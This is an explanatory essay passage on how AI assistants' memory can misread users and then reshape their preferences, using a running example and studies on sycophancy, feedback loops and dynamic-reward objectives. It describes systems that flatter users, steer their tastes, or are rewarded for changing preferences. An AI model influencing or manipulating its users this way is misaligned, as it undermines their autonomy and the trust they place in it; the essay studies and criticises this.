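Asking for confirmation works only if the assistant asks Nadia, whose answer would add new information. When Xiang and colleagues instead asked the model "Are you sure?", its results got worse by an average of 10 to 28 percentage points, depending on the memory system. If each question again loses Nadia 0.2 points, confirming 32 entries would lose her 6.4 points and, at the rate in Dash and colleagues' audit, turn up about three doubtful ones. The assistant could ask only about entries that will affect many later answers, such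 as "Nadia prefers short answers", and skip those like "Nadia is flying to Lisbon on Thursday".

Users can also inspect and edit what an assistant has stored, but neither audit measured how often they do. In the audit by Dash and colleagues, 40 of the 65 people with entries had never explicitly told ChatGPT to remember or forget anything. Users who do read their entries may still miss a misreading. Nadia would notice the name of a former employer at once, but she might agree with "prefers short answers". She would be more likely to object if the assistant showed her what it does with that entry, such as leaving out the terms of contracts.

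### When the assistant remembers too little

An assistant that stored much less would make fewer of these mistakes, but its users would have to repeat themselves. That can happen even when the assistant has stored the right information. In MemPABench, the test environment from Li and colleagues, one simulated user objected to a reminder she had not asked for, and four memory systems all stored her objection. When a similar occasion came up, three of them failed to retrieve it and the assistant again chose to contact her often, so she would have had to object again.

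This was typical of the three systems that search their memory for each request. Li and colleagues tested whether assistants chose the kind of interaction a user wanted, such as how much to explain or when to ask for permission. Assistants using these systems were right about 50% of the time, the same as with no memory and only slightly better than guessing (45%). An assistant that always kept a single file of notes in view was right 59% of the time.

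But the file also led the assistants to apply preferences in the wrong settings. Some users wanted different things at work and in private. With the file, the assistants got both right in 14% of such cases, compared with 22% without any memory. In 27%, they applied a preference from one setting to the other. The users were simulated, so the study can't show how many repeated questions a real person would accept in exchange for fewer misapplied preferences.

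Part of this trade-off comes from how assistants word their entries. Nadia's assistant could have written: "Before a flight in May, Nadia asked for a two-line summary of a contract. She did not reply to an offer of short answers in general." With that entry, it could still keep her next airport summary short without being asked, but it would have no reason to shorten its answer about a three-year contract.

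## When the assistant changes the preferences it is learning

The entry "Nadia prefers short answers" was false when the assistant saved it, but after a year of short answers it may be true. Nadia has got used to reading two lines and moving on, and a full page now tires her. Anyone who checked the entry against her behaviour or asked her would conclude that the assistant had been right.

### Why one history cannot show the influence

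To add this to the running example, suppose that each day Nadia's β moves 1% of the way towards the level of initiative she gets. The assistant is stuck at x = 0.5 and believes that α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, while the true values are α = 0 and β = 1.

Her β then falls to 0.68 after a hundred days and 0.51 after a year. Her average benefit falls from 0.5 to about 0.25, which the assistant explains by lowering its estimate of α to 0. Both estimates are now almost exactly right, and x = 0.5 really is her best level. But her net benefit is about 0.125 points a day, whereas an assistant that had started at x = 1 would have kept her β at 1 and her net benefit at 0.5.

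The record can't show whether the assistant lowered β, or whether β was 0.5 all along and something else, such as a harder job, lowered α. Both explanations give an average benefit of 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.99ᵗ on day t. If the assistant had varied its initiative, the record could show that β fell, but not whether it would have fallen anyway.

Settling that would require a record of the same year in Nadia's life without the assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence by this comparison. The *natural evolution* of a person's reward function is how it would have changed if the system had done nothing, and a policy influences the person if it leads to a different evolution. Nobody can observe the same year both with and without the assistant. The assistant could alternate between months of more and less initiative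 and check whether β changes accordingly, but this works only for influences that wear off.

### What experiments have measured

Experimenters can't observe how the same person's preferences would have developed with a different assistant, so they randomly assign different assistants to different people. This lets them estimate the average effect on a group, but not the effect on any one person in it.

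Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with a chatbot or a stranger. They then assigned partners at random, regardless of people's choices. After five minutes of chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose a chatbot next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The difference appeared both among people who had first chosen the chatbot and among those who had chosen the stranger.

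About two thirds of participants had wanted the chatbot beforehand, so most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again, rather than from people the chatbot won over. Participants may also have learned what each partner was like. As in the assistive bandit, that would change their requests without changing their values.

In another trial, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations were personal. The trial compared topics of conversation, and every group used ChatGPT, so it cannot show what would have happened without an assistant.

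*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a group that used no chatbot. For three weeks, the other participants discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. People normally preferred friends and family to a chatbot for such discussions, but the agreeable chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral one. Its users were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. These effects are small, but the chatbots kept no memory between conversations, and an assistant with a memory of its user might have larger ones.

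Personal knowledge seems to make advice more influential. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 59.2% of participants whose advice used their personal context reconsidered their decision, compared with 35.0% of those whose advice did not, even though the recommendation and the evidence were the same. Ratings of the AI, including trust and willingness to return, did not detectably differ between the groups, so a company that monitors only ratings would miss this influence.

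Studies of *choice blindness* tell people that they have a preference they lack, which none of the experiments above did. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had 32 people choose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes presented the rejected face as the chosen one and asked participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 17% of these swaps as they happened.

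Afterwards, participants rated all the faces. On average, they rated their original choice 0.68 standard deviations higher than the other face if they had explained nothing, 0.91 if they had explained their real choice, and 0.38 if they had explained the false one. About two weeks later, these differences had disappeared. One false report therefore had a brief effect, but an assistant that acts on a false entry repeats it every day.

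The assistant's wording may matter too. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which even an arbitrary choice made people like an option more, but only if they believed that they, not a computer, had made it. If this carries over to assistants, "Here is the short version you prefer" would change Nadia's tastes more than "I have kept this short".

### When interests run to extremes

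Small effects can add up if the assistant responds to each change by giving the user more of the same. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models this for systems that choose which videos, articles or products to show someone. Each time the system shows an item, the user's interest in it changes by an amount that depends on how interested she already is and on chance. Her interest is *weakly degenerate* if it keeps reaching points ever further from where it began. It is *strongly degenerate* if it also stays away, so that she ends up either obsessed with the item or repelled by it.

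If the system never stops showing the item, fairly mild conditions are enough for either weak or strong degeneracy. For weak degeneracy, there must be a level above which her interest always has some chance of rising at the next step, and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that no step exceeds a fixed size and that, once her interest is far enough from the middle, the average step moves it further out by at least a fixed amount.

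In the simulations, a user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises her interest by δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. At μ = 0 she is equally likely to do either, so her interest stays the same on average. At μ = 1 she clicks 73% of the time, so her interest grows by an average of 0.46δ per showing, and this growth speeds up as μ rises.

In the simulation, interests run to an extreme only for items with a positive δ, not for every item as Jiang and colleagues conclude. About half of the items have a negative δ, and the user tires of these as she clicks on them. The average step then moves her interest back toward the middle, and in practice it stays near there. Whether Nadia's tastes run to extremes would similarly depend on whether getting something makes her want more or less of it.

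Random exploration can free an assistant from a misreading of the user, but it can either slow or speed up the drift of her interests to extremes. A system that knows her interests exactly and always shows her favourites usually causes the fastest drift, and adding noise to its choices usually slows it. But a system that still has to learn her interests can speed up the drift by exploring, because it may discover the items whose appeal grows fastest. Even a system that picks items entirely at random produces extreme interests, though slowly.

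Jiang and colleagues propose showing each item only a limited number of times, which requires a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time. A video site can manage this, but Nadia's assistant can't, because some of her preferences concern things it can't replace with new ones, such as the length of its answers and her only sister.

### How far ahead the user must look

Nadia could also resist by reacting in ways that push the assistant towards what she wants. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead a user has to look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, an algorithm tries to maximise the time people spend with it. It can offer tempting content, which holds their attention longer, or content that some of them value more. A user decides rationally whether to engage, but once she starts, impulse determines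 how long she stays. The algorithm infers what type of user she is from what she accepts and refuses.

Suppose the assistant can end Nadia's working day with a briefing worth 1 point to her or a long chat about the news worth 0.8. If enough other users like the chat best, the assistant will offer it to her too until she refuses. Refusing loses her 0.8 points now and gains her 0.2 in every later interaction. With a discount factor of γ per interaction, refusing pays only if her horizon satisfies

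1/(1 − γ) > r_b/(r_b − r_a),

where r_b is the value of the briefing and r_a that of the chat. Here she has to look more than 5 interactions ahead, and if the chat were worth 0.95, more than 20. A user with a shorter horizon accepts every chat, and the algorithm keeps offering them.

A button for showing disinterest can reduce this burden even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Suppose pressing it takes 0.1 points' worth of effort. If the chat holds Nadia twice as long as the briefing, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. If the chat holds her four times as long, the horizon falls only to 4.5, so the button helps less when the temptation is stronger.

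An assistant that learned only from Nadia would be easier to steer. If the chat holds her attention twice as long as the briefing, she can make the briefing the better choice for the algorithm by refusing the chat more than half of the time, whatever her horizon. But Shirali assumes that users' strategies are already available to the algorithm, and that users know what each option is worth to them and keep the same interests throughout a session. If the assistant has changed Nadia's tastes, she may no longer want to steer it back.

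### Which preferences to serve

A company could try to build an assistant that needs no steering, but it would have to decide which preferences the assistant should serve when they change. Carroll and colleagues formulate this problem by extending the *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. In a *dynamic-reward MDP* (DR-MDP), the reward function can change too. It has five parts:

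- S is the set of states of the world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in, covering her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that the person gives to a step when her cognitive state is θ.

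So the same person can score the same step differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best when judged from every cognitive state the person could reach.

Suppose the assistant gives Nadia either full or short answers for a month at a time, and each month she prefers the kind she got the month before.

| Nadia's present preference | Score for full answers | Score for short answers |
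|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 1 | −1 |
| Short answers | 0 | 3 |

She starts out preferring full answers. If she gets them for twelve months, and each month is scored by the preferences she has at the time, the total is 12. If she gets short answers, she comes to prefer them after the first month, so the total is −1 for that month plus 3 for each of the other eleven, or 32. An assistant that maximises this total will change her preferences, although the year scores −12 by her original ones. The two policies tie at 2 points over two months, and changing her preferences gives the higher total over three months or more.

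The numbers do not show whether the change is bad for her. If the options were staying at home and going swimming, and she came to love swimming, the same table would describe a good assistant. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their example, in which a system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

They compare eight objectives. The next table applies them to the example and treats full answers as what Nadia would get if the assistant did nothing special. In the last column, an earlier misreading has already made her prefer short answers.

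| Objective | Preferences that score each month | If she first prefers full answers | If she first prefers short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has that month | Short | Short |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Short | Short |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Full | Short |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, ignoring later months | Full | Short |
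| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without influence | Full | Short for a month, then full |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has that month, but influence is forbidden | Full | Full |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could have, none of which may lose out | Full | Full |

Real-time and final reward both encourage influence. Systems that learn from clicks approximate real-time reward, since people click according to their preferences at the time. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers are closer to final reward, which encourages influence even more. Final reward makes influence worthwhile over a single month, because only Nadia's opinion at the end counts.

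An assistant that optimizes initial reward can keep a person's preferences as they were when learning began. If Nadia already prefers short answers at that point and later drifts back towards full ones, the assistant will keep sending short ones until she prefers those again. MERIT-IRL gives the earliest actions most of the weight, so the reward it learns would be close to the one such an assistant optimizes.

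But optimizing for a person's initial preferences can also lead an assistant to influence that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life and keeps him there even though he comes to hate it.

Ignoring the future does not reliably prevent influence either. Clickbait brings immediate reward but makes users distrust the system later, so only a system that looks further ahead has reason to avoid it. But looking further ahead can also give a system reason to change a person's preferences. Suppose a permanent change would allow a higher long-run average reward, scored by the new preferences, than is possible without it. Carroll and colleagues prove that a system maximising real-time reward will then cause the change if its horizon is long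 enough, however much the person dislikes it at first.

Natural shifts and constrained real-time reward depend on how Nadia would have changed without the assistant, which one history can't show. Using either also means giving up the chance to help her change in a better way than she would have alone. ParetoUD avoids choosing between her possible selves by requiring that none of them would have been better off without the assistant's intervention. This often leaves doing nothing as the only option. In the example, the assistant could never send a short answer, even if Nadia asked for one.

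### Whose preferences count

Choosing any of these objectives means deciding whose preferences count, a question philosophers have debated without AI in mind. One answer is to trust the later self. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may nudge people towards a choice if they would approve of the nudge afterwards, on careful reflection.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) objects that the nudge itself may produce the approval. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers to remain childless, adopts a child after a government nudge, and comes to love the child so much that they are glad they adopted. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021), the government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail, and the parent is still glad. Nadia's approval of short answers would likewise be weak evidence, because the assistant may have produced it.

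Requiring the person to approve of a nudge beforehand as well as afterward does not solve the problem. Pettigrew describes a man who prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, but who values his life as a parent much less than he valued his childless life. At both times he would approve of a nudge toward adoption, even though it leaves him worse off.

Another answer is that people's deeper preferences never change. Someone who loves rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along. This resembles the distinction between preferences and values, and it fits many of Nadia's changes at work. But as Pettigrew points out, it is hard to name a constant preference that would explain both not wanting a child and later wanting one more than anything.

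Asking instead which preferences a person would prefer to have may not help, because these higher-order preferences often change together with the others. Defining values as what Nadia would endorse on reflection has the same problem, because her answer may depend on when she reflects.

Pettigrew (2018) argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that a person is like a group of past, present and future selves, and should decide by a weighted average of those selves' values. Suppose the would-be parent now gives 12 points to a childless life and 8 to parenthood, but would give parenthood 128 points after adopting. If his present self has three times the weight of his future self, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. A childless life scores 12, since he would keep his present values. In the unhappy case, he gives parenthood 128 points before adopting and 12 after, for a weighted average of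 99, while a childless life scores 120. The method therefore recommends adoption only in the first case.

The main objection concerns the weights. Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* discusses Fernando, who can commit part of his pension to charity but knows that he will later want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. The theory's rational rules allow either decision, depending on how much weight he gives each of his selves. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one. Burri replies that, on that suggestion, Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later, should commit herself to the portraits.

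An assistant may be able to affect how enthusiastic the future parent is about adoption. With the weights above, the weighted average favors adoption whenever the future parent gives it more than 24 points, whatever produced the enthusiasm. Real-time reward has the same weakness.

Agnes Callard focuses on who brings about the change rather than which self approves of it. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, she distinguishes *aspiration*, in which a person acquires new values through her own work, from changes that someone or something else makes to her. Suppose Nadia wants to learn to love classical music but still enjoys podcasts more. An assistant that serves only her current preferences will soon stop playing symphonies. According to Callard's *Proleptic Reasons*, someone like Nadia knows that she does not yet fully appreciate the value she is pursuing,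 so her reasons can't come entirely from values she already has. Getting used to short answers, by contrast, takes no work on Nadia's part.

The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. If real learners are already drawn to the music, ordinary desires may explain what they do without a new kind of reason. Nadia's record may look the same to an assistant whether she is learning to love symphonies or merely putting up with them, so she would have to tell it which is true.

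The assistant could save such a request in her own words, with its date, and later treat progress towards it differently from changes she never asked for. With short answers, it could tell her that it began shortening them a year ago, before she had said she wanted this, and offer her a month of full ones. The assistant would still have influenced her choice at the end of the month, but she would have recently tried both options.
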